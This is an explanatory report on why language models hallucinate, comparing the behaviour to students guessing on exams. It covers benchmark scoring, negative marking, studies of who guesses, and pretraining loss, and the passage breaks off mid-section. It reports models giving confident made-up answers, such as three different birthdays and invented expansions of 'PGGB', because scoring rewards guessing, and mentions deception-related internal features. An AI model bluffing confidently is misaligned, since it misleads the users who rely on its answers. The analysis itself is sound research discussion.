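# Language model hallucination compared with guessing on exams

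## What is being compared?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods as fluently and confidently as facts. Researchers call this error hallucination. Since 2025, several researchers and writers have explained it by comparing the model to a student who guesses on an exam.

A student who cannot answer a multiple-choice question might fill in a bubble at random, because a wrong answer will be penalized no more than a blank. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues give an example of hallucination in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of the lead author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to reply with just the day and month if it knew. It gave a different date in each of three attempts (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), but Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

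The comparison is imperfect. Nobody told the student to leave unknown questions blank, but the model's prompt included nearly that instruction. A random guess on a four-option question has a one in four chance of being right, compared with about one in 365 for a random date. DeepSeek-V3 was also not being graded when it answered. The comparison rests on the claim that the model learned its way of answering under a marking scheme like the student's and kept the habit in ordinary use, where answers are not graded.

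### The terms

This report uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible false statement that a language model presents as fact. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language summary published alongside the paper, gives nearly the same definition. This definition excludes gibberish and correct guesses. If DeepSeek-V3 had named the right day, its answer would still have been a guess, because guessing depends on how an answer is produced, but it would not have been a hallucination. Some researchers instead define hallucination as output with no grounding in the training data or the prompt, and a lucky guess might count under that definition.

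Hallucinations also include errors about the prompt itself. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. Other models gave answers as high as 7. The correct answer is 1, which any reader can check from the question. Researchers call an error that contradicts the user's prompt intrinsic, and an error about the outside world, such as a wrong birthday, extrinsic.

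Some writers prefer the word "confabulation", which neurologists use for false memories that a patient reports without meaning to deceive. In AI research the word sometimes has a narrower meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it only for cases where a model lacks the knowledge to support an answer but answers anyway, so that repeated attempts give arbitrary and incompatible results. The three birthdays fit that definition, though they would fit it less well if the model had given the same wrong date every time.

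Abstention means declining to answer. A student abstains by leaving an exam question blank, and a language model by responding with "I don't know" or similar. A request for more information can also serve as abstention, since it avoids committing to an answer.

Exams treat blank answers in two main ways. Under zero marking, a right answer earns one mark, and a wrong answer or a blank earns nothing. AI papers call this binary grading, or accuracy. Negative marking differs only in that a wrong answer loses marks. The United Nations University's *Why AI Keeps Making Up Facts* points out that older versions of the SAT, the American college admission test, worked this way. Under zero marking, a guess with any chance of being right is worth more than a blank, while under negative marking, whether to guess depends on how likely the answer is to be right.

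A language model's equivalent of an exam paper is a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks on which developers score their models. SimpleQA, for example, consists of 4,326 short factual questions, including one about the years in which the Mexican general Santa Anna was vice president. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and public leaderboards rank models by them.

Language models are trained in two broad stages, and the two best-known versions of the exam comparison put the exam at different stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large corpus. This gives it grammar and most of its factual knowledge, but at this point it only continues text and is not yet an assistant. In post-training, developers use worked examples, human preferences and rewards to train the model to answer questions and follow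 instructions, and often to hallucinate less.

### Models in exam mode

Kalai wrote the paper with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, then also at OpenAI, and Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech. They posted it as a preprint in September 2025, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026.

Kalai and colleagues' account has two parts, and only one is about exams. The other is a statistical argument about pretraining. A model that has seen enough text will rarely make spelling mistakes, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so the model has no way to work out a stranger's birthday if it appeared in the training data only once or not at all. Kalai and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a pretrained model will make errors about such facts even if every sentence in its training data is true.

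The comparison with students is meant to explain why hallucinations persist after post-training, even though developers want fewer of them and have methods that reduce them. When unsure, students guess on multiple-choice exams and bluff on written ones, giving plausible answers in which they have little confidence. The bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" when an honest answer would be "sometime in autumn". Most benchmarks give zero points for both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model also gains by guessing when unsure.

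A thought experiment in the preprint shows how the pressure works. Model A signals its uncertainty correctly and never hallucinates. Model B is the same except that it always guesses when unsure. Some of B's guesses will be right and the wrong ones lose no points, so B finishes above A on nearly every leaderboard. This matters even if neither model wants a high score, because developers choose training data, methods and finished models partly by benchmark scores. If they choose by accuracy, they will tend to choose B.

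People learn outside school that admitting ignorance can be useful. On this account, language models do not learn this, because the tests that count keep rewarding guesses. The preprint describes them as always in "test-taking" mode, and the *Nature* version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), uses the phrase "exam mode".

The revision also opens with a new example. In November 2025 the authors asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude a closed-end investment fund, and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none replied that it did not know or asked where the user had seen the letters. In one way the example suits the argument better than the birthday does, because a careful person given four letters without context would ask a question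 back.

In both versions, Kalai and colleagues propose keeping the existing benchmarks but changing the scoring, so that a model no longer does worse by abstaining when it is unsure. They think that adding a few specialised hallucination tests would achieve little while the main leaderboards went on rewarding guesses. In both versions they also want the question to state the scoring, for instance that a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1. The *Nature* version calls such a question an open rubric. A closed rubric leaves the test-taker to work out, or assume, the penalty for an error.

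### Shameless guesses

The other main statement of the comparison is the blogger Scott Alexander's essay *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, published in March 2026. Alexander begins by objecting to the word "hallucination", which he thinks misleads readers into supposing that AI systems are crazy or that they fail in ways no human mind could. He thinks they say false things for the same reason he did at school.

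When Alexander did not know the answer to a multiple-choice question, he filled in bubble C, which schoolchildren believed was the best guess. He reckons this may have added a tenth of a point to his grade average. A few classmates thought guessing was dishonest and refused. He found them hard to understand until he noticed that he never guessed on short-answer questions, even though the same logic applied. If a question asked who invented something in American history, he could have written "Thomas Edison" and been right, by his estimate, one time in ten. If it asked who negotiated a treaty, he could have written "John Smith" and been right about one time in 10,000. Guessing this way throughout school might have earned him one extra point and lost him none.

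Alexander then extends the logic to essay questions. A student who knows nothing about the cotton gin, the machine that separates cotton fibre from seed, could still write a full answer with sources. In Alexander's example, Edison invents the cotton gin in 1910, "gin" means the drink, cheap spirits lead to Prohibition, and a historian called John Smith is cited in support. The chance that such an essay is right may be one in a million, but that is still better than leaving the page blank.

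Alexander thinks shame keeps students from writing like this. He still remembers how embarrassing it was when one boy tried it in a twelfth-grade presentation. For almost everyone, the prospect of looking like an idiot outweighs a tiny chance of a better grade. He writes that AI systems have no shame and that nothing else in their situation holds them back.

A model starts out with random settings and has to predict the next token of a text. When it predicts badly, the training process adjusts the settings towards whatever would have predicted better, and this happens trillions of times. Alexander argues that even the trained model is guessing. If a sentence breaks off after "my friend Mr.", nobody can know which surname follows, so the best guess is a common one such as Smith. Over a long enough training run, even wild guesses are sometimes right. He compares training to taking a hundred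 trillion history classes and getting a gold star for one fake essay in every million.

Alexander concludes that training rewards a right guess and does not punish a wrong one, so the rational strategy is always to guess, and that models keep guessing when ordinary users ask them questions. He therefore asks why models sometimes do not hallucinate, rather than why they do. He attributes this to post-training, in which companies take a model that hallucinates all the time and reduce the rate until they consider it acceptable.

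Alexander and the OpenAI group both compare the model to a student who guesses, but they differ on what counts as the exam. Alexander treats pretraining as the exam and post-training as remedial teaching. Kalai and colleagues also expect post-training to reduce hallucination, and say that it has, but their exam is the benchmark, which comes at the end of the process and keeps pushing models back towards guessing. If pretraining alone instils the habit, new scoring rules for benchmarks do not address its cause, though they might still give developers a reason to work harder at removing it.

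Alexander also reports that when researchers look inside a model during a hallucination, they find activity in features related to deception. Features are internal patterns that researchers have linked to particular concepts. He therefore first called the essay "Lies, Not Hallucinations", but friends talked him out of it. A model that produces "John Smith" isn't withholding a truer answer, as a liar would, because it has no better one. Alexander concluded that the model gives its real best guess while knowing that the guess is very probably wrong.

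Alexander also cares about the word because some critics cite hallucinations as proof that language models are blind pattern-matchers, arguing that no normal mind would fail so strangely. Calling the errors guesses removes that argument. For Alexander, it also makes them a failure of alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. In his view, the model is competent at the task training set for it, but that task was not the one its makers had in mind.

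Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* rejects the word "hallucination" because it implies a faculty that normally represents the world and has briefly gone wrong. It argues that ChatGPT never tries to represent the world, only to produce humanlike text, and that the right word for the result is "bullshit", meaning speech whose producer does not care whether it is true. This view conflicts with the exam comparison, because a student who guesses is still trying to give the right answer, the only one that earns the mark.

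### Three claims in one

"Models hallucinate for the same reason that students guess" sounds like a single thesis, but it contains three.

The descriptive claim is that a hallucination is a guess, meaning that the model lacks the knowledge but produces a specific answer anyway. This could be true of some hallucinations and false of others. *New sources of inaccuracy?*, a commentary on how to study AI errors, opens with a case from February 2025 in which Google's AI Overview, the machine-written summary in search results, presented an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers as fact. The closest equivalent in a school is a student who gives a wrong answer because they believed a bad book, not because they guessed.

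The causal claim is that scoring produced the habit of guessing, either in pretraining, as Alexander argues, or through benchmarks. Evidence for the description does not settle this. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) put the same questions to five models with and without a referent, the person or thing being asked about. When the referent was missing, the models asked for clarification in about a third of cases and guessed in the rest, and their wrong guesses were hedged no more often than their other wrong answers. That pattern would be expected under zero marking, but the study cautions that it shows how the models respond and not why, and a habit of guessing could have other origins. The claim also varies in strength. The preprint's abstract argues that models hallucinate "because" training and evaluation reward guessing, while OpenAI grants that evaluations "do not directly cause" hallucinations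 and says that they encourage guessing.

The claim about remedy is that changing how answers are scored would reduce hallucinations. The OpenAI group makes this claim, but Alexander does not, and his essay proposes no change to scoring. The remedy could work even if the causal claim is false. A student who guesses out of bravado, and has never thought about the marking scheme, may still stop once wrong answers are penalized. The remedy could also fail even if the causal claim is true, since developers might ignore the new scores, or a model might be unable to tell its guesses from its knowledge.

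Each of the three can therefore be right or wrong separately, although the remedy depends partly on the description. Deducting points for wrong answers gives test-takers a reason to leave a question blank only when they have some doubt about their answer, so it would do little for the student who trusted the bad book.

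## When does guessing pay on an exam, and do examinees act on it?

How much doubt should make a student leave a question blank depends on how many marks a wrong answer costs. Let p be the probability that the student's answer is right. Let L, the penalty, be the marks the examiner takes off for a wrong answer when a right one earns 1. The student gains 1 mark with probability p and loses L marks with probability 1 − p, so answering earns, on average,

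p − L(1 − p).

A blank earns nothing. Answering is therefore the better choice whenever this expression is above zero, which rearranges to

p > L/(1 + L).

The quantity on the right is the threshold, t. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 0.5, so the student should answer if the answer is more likely right than wrong. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9. Under zero marking, the penalty L is 0, so t is also 0.

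An examiner who wants a particular threshold can rearrange the formula to find the penalty, L = t/(1 − t). Kalai and colleagues use this version when they propose stating penalties in the questions put to models. Their 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 0.75, but the formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two-thirds.

Examiners can create the same incentive without deducting marks by giving t marks for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Answering earns p on average, so the student should again answer when p is above t. This is the same scheme on a different scale. Multiplying the marks for a right answer, a blank and a wrong answer under negative marking (1, 0 and −L) by 1 − t and then adding t gives 1, t and 0. For the same set of answers, every candidate's total changes by the same formula, so the candidates finish in the same order. For instance, a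 penalty of 1 for each error is equivalent to half a mark for each blank.

All of this assumes that the student wants the highest average mark, but a student may care only about passing. A student who is one mark short of passing with one question left should answer it however poor the odds, because failing by two marks is no worse than failing by one. A student who already has exactly enough marks to pass should leave the last question blank unless certain of the answer.

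### Four worked cases

When wrong answers and blanks both score zero, a blind guess on a one-mark question with four options earns a quarter of a mark on average. A student who knows nothing can therefore expect 10 marks out of 40 by guessing on every question.

Multiple-choice questions on the old SAT had five options, and a wrong answer lost a quarter of a mark. The threshold for guessing is then 0.2, which is also the chance that a blind guess is right, so a blind guess earns 0.2 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0 marks on average. A student who can rule out one option has a one in four chance of guessing right and earns 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.0625 on average. Ruling out two options raises that to about 0.17.

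Blind guessing raises the expected score on a true/false exam even when a wrong answer loses half a mark. With that penalty, a guess is worthwhile if its chance of being right is above one third. A coin flip is right half the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 marks. Students should therefore answer every question, because they always give their preferred answer at least an even chance of being right. If they gave it less, they would prefer the other answer. The penalty would have to reach a full mark before blind guessing stopped raising the expected score.

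The chance p of guessing a stranger's birthday correctly is about 1 in 365. If wrong answers score zero, a guess earns 0.0027 marks on average. A penalty of 1/364 for a wrong answer reduces that average to zero, and with a penalty of 1 the guesser loses 0.99 marks on average. Knowing that the birthday falls in autumn improves the odds to about 1 in 91, and a penalty of 1/90 then makes the average zero.

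| Question | Penalty (L) | Threshold (t) | Chance of being right | Average marks from guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four options, zero marking | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Five options, blind guess | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Five options, one ruled out | 1/4 | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| True/false, blind guess | 1/2 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Birthday, blind guess | 1/364 | 1/365 | 1/365 | 0 |

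A wrong-answer penalty much too small to discourage random guessing on a true/false exam is more than enough to make inventing a date lower the expected score. Multiple-choice exams need large penalties only because the right answer is among the listed options.

### Correcting for guessing

The SAT's quarter-mark penalty follows a general formula. A blind guess among k options is right with probability 1/k, so it scores zero on average if a wrong answer loses 1/(k − 1) of a mark. The penalty is therefore a quarter of a mark for five options, a third for four and a full mark for true/false. Testing specialists call this a correction for guessing, because the resulting score estimates how many answers a student knew.

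Suppose a student knows 60 answers on a 100-question exam with five options per question and guesses blindly on the other 40. On average, 8 of the guesses are right and 32 are wrong, for a raw score of 68. Deducting a quarter mark for each wrong answer brings the score back to 60.

The correction works only on average. With 40 blind guesses, luck will commonly move the corrected score about three marks either way. The correction also assumes that students either know an answer or have no idea. A student who can rule out two options has some knowledge, and still gains on average by guessing. But a student misled by a tempting wrong option can do worse than a blind guesser, and ends up with a lower score than their knowledge would have earned them.

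The statistician Andrew Gelman has argued for years that people misread this deduction. In *I guess it's all too late now* (2026), Gelman says that test-takers wrongly saw it as a "penalty for guessing". On a five-option question a blind guess and a blank have the same average value, so the deduction gives nobody a reason to avoid guessing, and a student with any useful knowledge has a reason to guess. (Gelman's post gives the old SAT four options, which would make even a blind guess profitable. Readers corrected this to five in the comments.)

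Gelman suggests giving nothing for a wrong answer and a quarter mark for a blank. On a four-option test such as the current SAT, a blank would then earn exactly what a random guess earns on average. One reader liked the idea because students with a hunch would have to judge whether it had more than a 25% chance of being right. By the conversion above, this is the old correction in another form, without the discomfort of losing marks.

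### Exams that take marks off

The College Board dropped the SAT's deduction for wrong answers when it redesigned the test in 2016, and cut the options per question from five to four. It said it wanted to encourage students to give their best answer to every question. In 2011, it had already dropped the deduction from its Advanced Placement exams, which high school students take for college credit. The Educational Testing Service has also dropped it from the subject tests of the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school. The GRE's general test has no deduction either.

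Gelman gives a less flattering account of why the SAT dropped its quarter-mark penalty for wrong answers: it was "freaking people out" and perhaps confusing them. Gelman also repeats an objection to the change that the blogger Mark Palko made about a decade earlier. Because the SAT is timed and a blind guess now scores more on average than a blank, students who are running out of time have to stop working shortly before the end and fill in the remaining bubbles at random.

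Two of India's largest entrance exams, JEE Main for engineering and NEET for medicine, still deduct marks for wrong answers. Both give 4 marks for a right answer to a multiple-choice question and take off 1 for a wrong one. With four options, the deduction would have to be 1.33 marks to cancel the expected gain from blind guessing, so a random answer earns a quarter of a mark on average. A NEET candidate who answered all 180 questions at random could expect 45 marks out of 720.

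The American Mathematics Competitions reward blanks instead. Each question has five options, and a right answer earns 6 points, a blank 1.5 and a wrong answer nothing. A blind guess averages 1.2 points, less than a blank. Ruling out one option raises the average to 1.5, the same as a blank, so guessing is better only after a contestant rules out at least two. This scoring is equivalent to negative marking with a penalty of one third of a right answer's value, which is stricter on guessers than the SAT was.

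### Asking students how sure they are

Negative marking reveals very little about how sure a student is. It only separates answers above the confidence threshold from those below, and treats a student who is 55% sure the same as one who is certain. Some examiners have tried asking students for more information about their confidence.

Tony Gardner-Medwin, a physiologist at University College London, developed a scheme called certainty-based marking. The student picks a certainty level of 1, 2 or 3 for each answer. A right answer earns 1, 2 or 3 marks at those levels, and a wrong one loses 0, 2 or 6. If the student has probability p of being right, the average marks at the three levels are p, 4p − 2 and 9p − 6. Level 1 is best up to a probability of two-thirds, level 2 from there to 80%, and level 3 above that. A student who is only 50% sure but claims level 3 loses 1.5 marks on average, instead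 of gaining half a mark at level 1.

Unlike ordinary negative marking, this scheme gives students no reason to leave a question blank, because a wrong answer at level 1 loses no marks. Students do lose marks if they present a guess as knowledge and it is wrong.

A reader of Scott Alexander's post *Shut Up And Guess* (2009) recalled a rougher version from college lore, a chemistry exam that "was not popular with the students". Students could mark an answer "high confidence", for 5 points if right and −3 if wrong, or "low confidence", for 3 points if right and 0 if wrong. They could also take 1 point for admitting that they did not know. Low confidence has a higher expected score than the free point when the chance of being right is above one third, and high confidence has the highest expected score above 60%.

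In the fullest version, the student writes down a probability for every option. The examiner must then choose the scoring formula with care, because an obvious one rewards students for exaggerating their confidence. Suppose the mark is the probability that the student gave to the right answer. A student who is 70% sure that a statement is true would earn 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 on average by reporting 70%, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain.

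A proper scoring rule is one under which students earn the most, on average, by reporting the probabilities they really hold. The Brier score, named after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, is the usual example. In a version for true/false questions, a student who gives probability q to "true" scores 1 − (1 − q)² if the statement is true and 1 − q² if it is false. If the student's real probability is p, the average score comes to

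1 − p(1 − p) − (q − p)².

The student controls only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and lowers the score more the further the student overstates or understates their confidence. When p is 0.7, a student who reports 0.7 scores 0.79 on average, while one who claims certainty scores 0.70.

The logarithmic rule is harsher. Another of Alexander's readers used it to teach decision analysis, with four options per question. Putting 100% on the right answer earned 1 point, 25% earned nothing, and 0.1% lost about four points. Putting 0% on it scored minus infinity, so a student could fail the whole course through one careless zero. Some students wrote zeros at first, but most stopped after seeing what happened to a few classmates. The teacher remembered three students failing this way in eight years.

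Both rules reward calibration. Students do best if they say 80% when they would be right about 80% of the time, so they need to judge how much they know as well as know the subject. An ordinary threshold requires less calibration, but students still have to estimate p to apply it.

### The friends who would not guess

*Shut Up And Guess* describes people who could work out that guessing would raise their expected exam score but still wouldn't guess. Alexander wrote it 17 years before the essay on shameless guesses, which describes nearly the opposite problem. The exams, in a high-pressure postgraduate course, each had 150 true/false questions. A right answer earned 1 mark, a wrong one lost half a mark, and "don't know" earned nothing. The questions were so hard that a very able student might score little above 70%, so everyone faced at least a few dozen that they could answer with very low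 confidence or not at all.

This is the third case above, in which even a blind guess earns a quarter of a mark. After the first test, Alexander began to realise that nobody else in the class had answered every question. He explained the calculation to about five friends but persuaded none of them. On the next test they wrote "don't know" as often as before.

The friends gave various reasons. Some said that the maths must be flawed, or that maths does not always apply to the real world. Others insisted that they had no idea of the answers, which the calculation already assumes. Several expected to get more than half of their guesses wrong. If that were true, they could have gained marks by writing the opposite of whatever they guessed.

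Another worry was that all the guesses might go wrong together. One friend had left 30 questions unanswered. Alexander says that guessing on all of them would have added 7.5 marks on average, or 5% of the paper. The chance of all 30 being wrong is less than one in a billion. The friend would have lost marks overall only by getting fewer than 10 right, which has a probability of 2.1%. (Alexander first put it below 1% and changed it when a reader objected.) Someone just above a pass mark might reasonably refuse even that risk, but Alexander doubts that anyone could work out their running total so precisely.

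Alexander blames loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. He reports that on a test that takes off a full mark for an error, a typically loss-averse person would need to be about 79% sure before answering, although 50% is enough to break even. His exam took off half a mark, so a 50/50 guess would be unattractive only to someone who felt a lost mark more than twice as strongly as a gained one. Psychologists often estimate this ratio at around two, so loss aversion could just about explain leaving a single question blank. It explains 30 blanks less well, because 30 guesses almost always produce a net gain, and the friends would have to be weighing each question separately to overlook that.

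One friend, whom Alexander calls Larry, eventually accepted the arithmetic but objected on principle. He said tests should measure knowledge, not luck, and he wanted his score to reflect his ignorance. The last exam had eight options per question and no penalty, so a blind guess was worth an eighth of a mark, half as much as the guesses he had refused to make. Larry guessed on quite a few questions, explaining that guessing among eight options was not the same as guessing between two.

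Alexander concludes that Larry's principle was a cover for fear of losing marks. A reader suggested, more kindly, that students take a penalty as a sign that they are not supposed to guess, so guessing anyway feels like exploiting a loophole. An exam without a penalty gives them no such sign, so Larry could have been consistent. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from a story about five friends, told from memory. Under both, Larry responded to whether there was a penalty, not to how large it was.

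### Blanks in experiments and on real exams

Economists have studied the same behaviour more carefully, mostly because they suspected that it puts women at a disadvantage. If women are less willing to guess than men, they will score lower than men who know just as much on an exam that penalises wrong answers.

Baldiga (2014), in *Gender Differences in Willingness to Guess*, ran an experiment with 406 men and women in the Boston area, using practice questions from the SAT's history tests. The blog post *Should you guess on the SAT?* (2011) describes the design. Only some participants lost marks for wrong answers, and only some were told that the questions came from the SAT. Everyone first took the test with the option of skipping questions, then completed a task that measured their attitude to risk. Finally, they answered the same questions again without being allowed to skip any, which showed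 how much they had known about the questions they skipped the first time.

Every participant answered every question when wrong answers carried no penalty, but with a penalty, women answered significantly fewer than men. Baldiga found no difference between them in knowledge or confidence. Differences in attitude to risk explained less than half of the gap, and reminding people that they were taking an SAT did not change it. People who skipped questions scored significantly worse than those with the same knowledge who didn't, so they lost marks by leaving blanks, as Alexander's friends did.

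The first of these results is the closest here to a direct test of how people respond to zero marking. Their response was unanimous, but that may not hold everywhere. Ceibal, Uruguay's agency for digital education, selects applicants for a programming course with an online exam that deducts nothing for errors. Rosich, Suárez and colleagues report that women still leave more questions unanswered than men do. Perhaps some applicants assume there is a penalty, or have the same scruples about guessing as some of Alexander's schoolmates.

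Baldiga's participants had little at stake, so the best evidence on the effect of penalties comes from Chile, which removed the deduction for wrong answers from its national college entrance exam. In *The impact of penalties for wrong answers on the gender gap*, Coffman (formerly Baldiga) and Klinowski (2020) compared the results of similar candidates on similar exams before and after the change. Women had been skipping more questions than men, and removing the penalty reduced the difference. It also narrowed the gender gap in scores, mainly among the strongest candidates.

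Turkey's university entrance exam has kept its penalty, with four wrong answers cancelling one right one. Akyol, Key and Krishna (2022), in *Hit or miss?*, wanted to know how willing candidates were to guess, but had only their scores and not their answers to each question. They relied instead on the pattern that a penalty leaves in the scores. On a 40-question section with a quarter mark off for each error, for example, someone who answers everything can score 40, 38.75, 37.5 and so on in steps of 1.25. A score of 39 is possible only with a blank. The more candidates score exactly on those steps, the fewer are skipping questions.

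Akyol and colleagues found that women and high-ability candidates were more averse to risk, but that this had only a small effect on scores, probably because leaving a question blank loses few marks on average. With five options and a quarter mark deducted for a wrong answer, a candidate who can rule out one option loses an average of 0.0625 marks by leaving a blank, and one who can rule out two loses 0.17. Ten blanks would therefore lose them about 0.6 to 1.7 marks. On Alexander's exam, even a candidate with no knowledge would lose an average of 2.5 marks by leaving ten blanks. Akyol and colleagues conclude that a higher penalty would make the Turkish exam more precise, because lucky guesses would distort fewer scores, and would add very little bias against women.

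Atwater and Saygin (2020) also used Turkish data and found that women skipped significantly more questions than men, but only in the quantitative tracks. A general dislike of risk should show up in every subject, so confidence in a particular subject may matter as well.

Results from Spain are mixed. Funk and Perrone (2016), in *Gender Differences in Academic Performance*, set more than 500 undergraduates a microeconomics exam with two parts, only one of which penalized wrong answers. The researchers randomly varied which questions carried the penalty. Women did better than men on both parts, and their lead was larger on the part with the penalty. Attitude to risk affected which questions students answered but not their overall scores. Conde-Ruiz, Ganuza and García (2020) studied the 2019 exam that Spanish doctors take for specialist training posts. Well-prepared women skipped more questions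 than well-prepared men, but the difference was smaller than in earlier studies. Conde-Ruiz and colleagues doubt that abolishing the penalty would help women much, because the gap in results is largest among the top candidates, who leave very few blanks.

Men do not follow the threshold rule reliably either. In *Gender and Risk Aversion in Competitive Settings*, Varella Luna de Morais (2023) studied Brazil's entrance exam for graduate programmes in economics, which deducts marks for errors. Women left more questions blank, but both sexes departed from the strategy that would have maximised their scores.

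Gelman's version gives some credit for a blank and takes nothing away for a wrong answer. That may feel kinder than a penalty, but dislike of losing marks isn't the whole problem, because people still differ in how readily they give up a certain mark for an uncertain one. *Brave Boys and Play-it-Safe Girls*, by Iriberri and Rey-Biel, tested a similar rule in about 10,000 maths tests. A blank earned a mark on half the questions and nothing on the other half. Women left more blanks than men when blanks were rewarded.

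Another approach is to let students show partial knowledge, so they don't have to choose between committing to one answer and leaving the question blank. In elimination testing, students cross out the options they believe are wrong. *Elimination testing with adapted scoring reduces guessing and anxiety in multiple-choice assessments* compared this with ordinary negative marking and found that the share of students leaving at least one question blank fell by 28.3% on average, but average grades did not rise.

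Asking examinees how confident they are may also change who does well. *Negatively-Marked MCQ Assessments That Reward Partial Knowledge Do Not Introduce Gender Bias* cites an earlier study in which first-year university students answered SAT questions with no penalty for guessing, and men scored significantly higher. When the students also rated their confidence in each answer, the difference was no longer significant. PsyPost's *Updating the multiple choice test reveals a hidden cognitive advantage in women* describes a more recent experiment with a standard set of puzzles. Some participants had to pick one answer to each puzzle, while others could spread tokens across the options according to how sure they were. Women outperformed men in the token version because they were better at judging the risk in their own answers.

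## Does learning to predict text reward guessing?

Pretraining uses a scoring rule that would give a student no reason to pick one answer and hope it is right. Scott Alexander mistakenly treats it as an exam with no penalty for wrong answers.

A model in pretraining never hands in an answer. At each point in a text it assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training program checks which token did. The program scores the model by its loss, which training tries to make as small as possible:

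loss = −log p(x)

Here x is the text that came next, and p(x) is the probability that the model gave it. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0 when that probability is 100%, 0.69 when it is 50%, and 4.6 when it is 1%, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. The losses for successive tokens add up to the loss for the whole passage, so the formula works for a single word or a complete answer.

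This loss is the logarithmic rule from the decision-analysis class with its sign reversed. A model that assigns zero probability to the actual continuation receives an infinite loss, just as a student who assigned zero to the correct answer received a score of negative infinity. Because the rule is proper, the model minimizes its average loss by giving each continuation the probability with which it occurs in that context.

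Pretraining also has no equivalent of leaving an exam question blank. "I don't know" is a string of tokens like any other, and the best probability for a model to assign it depends on how often people write it at that point in a text.

### A stranger's birthday

Suppose a model has to predict the reply to a question about the birthday of someone who never appeared in its training data. Suppose also that in text of this kind, the reply is a date 80% of the time and "I don't know" the other 20%. The model has no reason to favour any of the 365 dates.

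Three models could handle this differently. The first puts 20% of its probability on "I don't know" and about 0.22% on each date. The second puts 90% on 3 July and splits the other 10% equally among the remaining dates and "I don't know". The third always abstains. The table shows how each would do on average in pretraining and on an exam with zero marking, where it submits one reply drawn from its probabilities.

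| Model | Average loss | Average marks under zero marking | Replies that are false dates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spreads its probability | 5.22 | 0.0022 | 79.8% |
| Commits to 3 July | 8.18 | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| Always abstains | Infinite | 0 | 0% |

The committed model ranks first under zero marking because it almost never gives up a possible mark by replying "I don't know", while the honest model ranks first by a wide margin under pretraining. Neither rule favours the model that always abstains, the only one of the three that never hallucinates.

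The honest model's probabilities describe its ignorance accurately. The falsehood appears only when a program draws one reply at random from them and shows it to a user, who sees "3 July" but not its 0.22% probability. A second draw would probably give another date, much as DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Kalai, although that model had also been through post-training. If the program always chose the most likely complete reply instead, the honest model would answer "I don't know", because that reply has a probability of 20% and each date has only 0.22%.

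Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, illustrate the difference between predicting text and generating it with a sentence about Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday. A phone keyboard that suggests "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful. A model that generates such sentences from scratch will nearly always produce a false one, because most of the lunches it could describe never happened. Pretraining tunes the model's probabilities for prediction, but the same probabilities are used to generate text.

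The 20% abstention rate in the example reflects how often the people who wrote the text didn't know a birthday, or said they didn't, not whether the model knows it. Real text probably contains far fewer abstentions, since people who don't know a stranger's birthday seldom write about it. Adding more abstentions to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, because a model that matches the writers' rate of abstention still doesn't abstain in the right places. Kalai and colleagues show that errors remain even when the text contains plenty of abstentions.

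### Why pretrained models are calibrated

The honest model in the table is an ideal. Real models resemble it to the extent that their probabilities are calibrated.

Kalai and colleagues consider a model that puts too much total probability on the replies it rates as likely. Scaling all of those probabilities down by the same small factor, and the rest up to compensate, would reduce the model's loss. If the total is too low, the opposite adjustment would reduce the loss. Any large model should be able to learn such a simple adjustment, so training should correct the mismatch.

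In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended this argument from single tokens to the meaning of whole answers and tested it. They sampled 50 answers to each question from a model, grouped those that meant the same thing, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers meant "Paris", for example, the model's confidence was 70%. They ran more than 650 evaluations on models from four families, using trivia, hard factual questions and mathematics.

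Nearly all pretrained models that answered directly were well calibrated, including some with fewer than a billion parameters. They were less well calibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step before answering. Nakkiran and colleagues suggest that this is because the model cannot predict what answer its reasoning will reach, so it can no longer make the simple adjustment. Their explanation is only partly proved, but the measurements support it. Post-trained models were often overconfident, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes the same contrast between pretrained and post-trained models on multiple-choice tasks.

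A model that is well calibrated on hard questions will vary its answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If it can answer only a tenth of some set of questions correctly, it will typically give its most common answer to each one in only about a tenth of its attempts, unlike a student who guesses by always filling in bubble C.

### The Is-It-Valid theorem

The birthday example assumed that every date was equally likely. Kalai and colleagues prove more generally that generating valid text is at least as hard as recognising it.

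The analysis divides a set of plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E. For hallucination, the errors are texts that contain a plausible falsehood. The analysis assumes that the training text contains no errors, which favors the model. The model's error rate is the probability that a text it generates falls in E.

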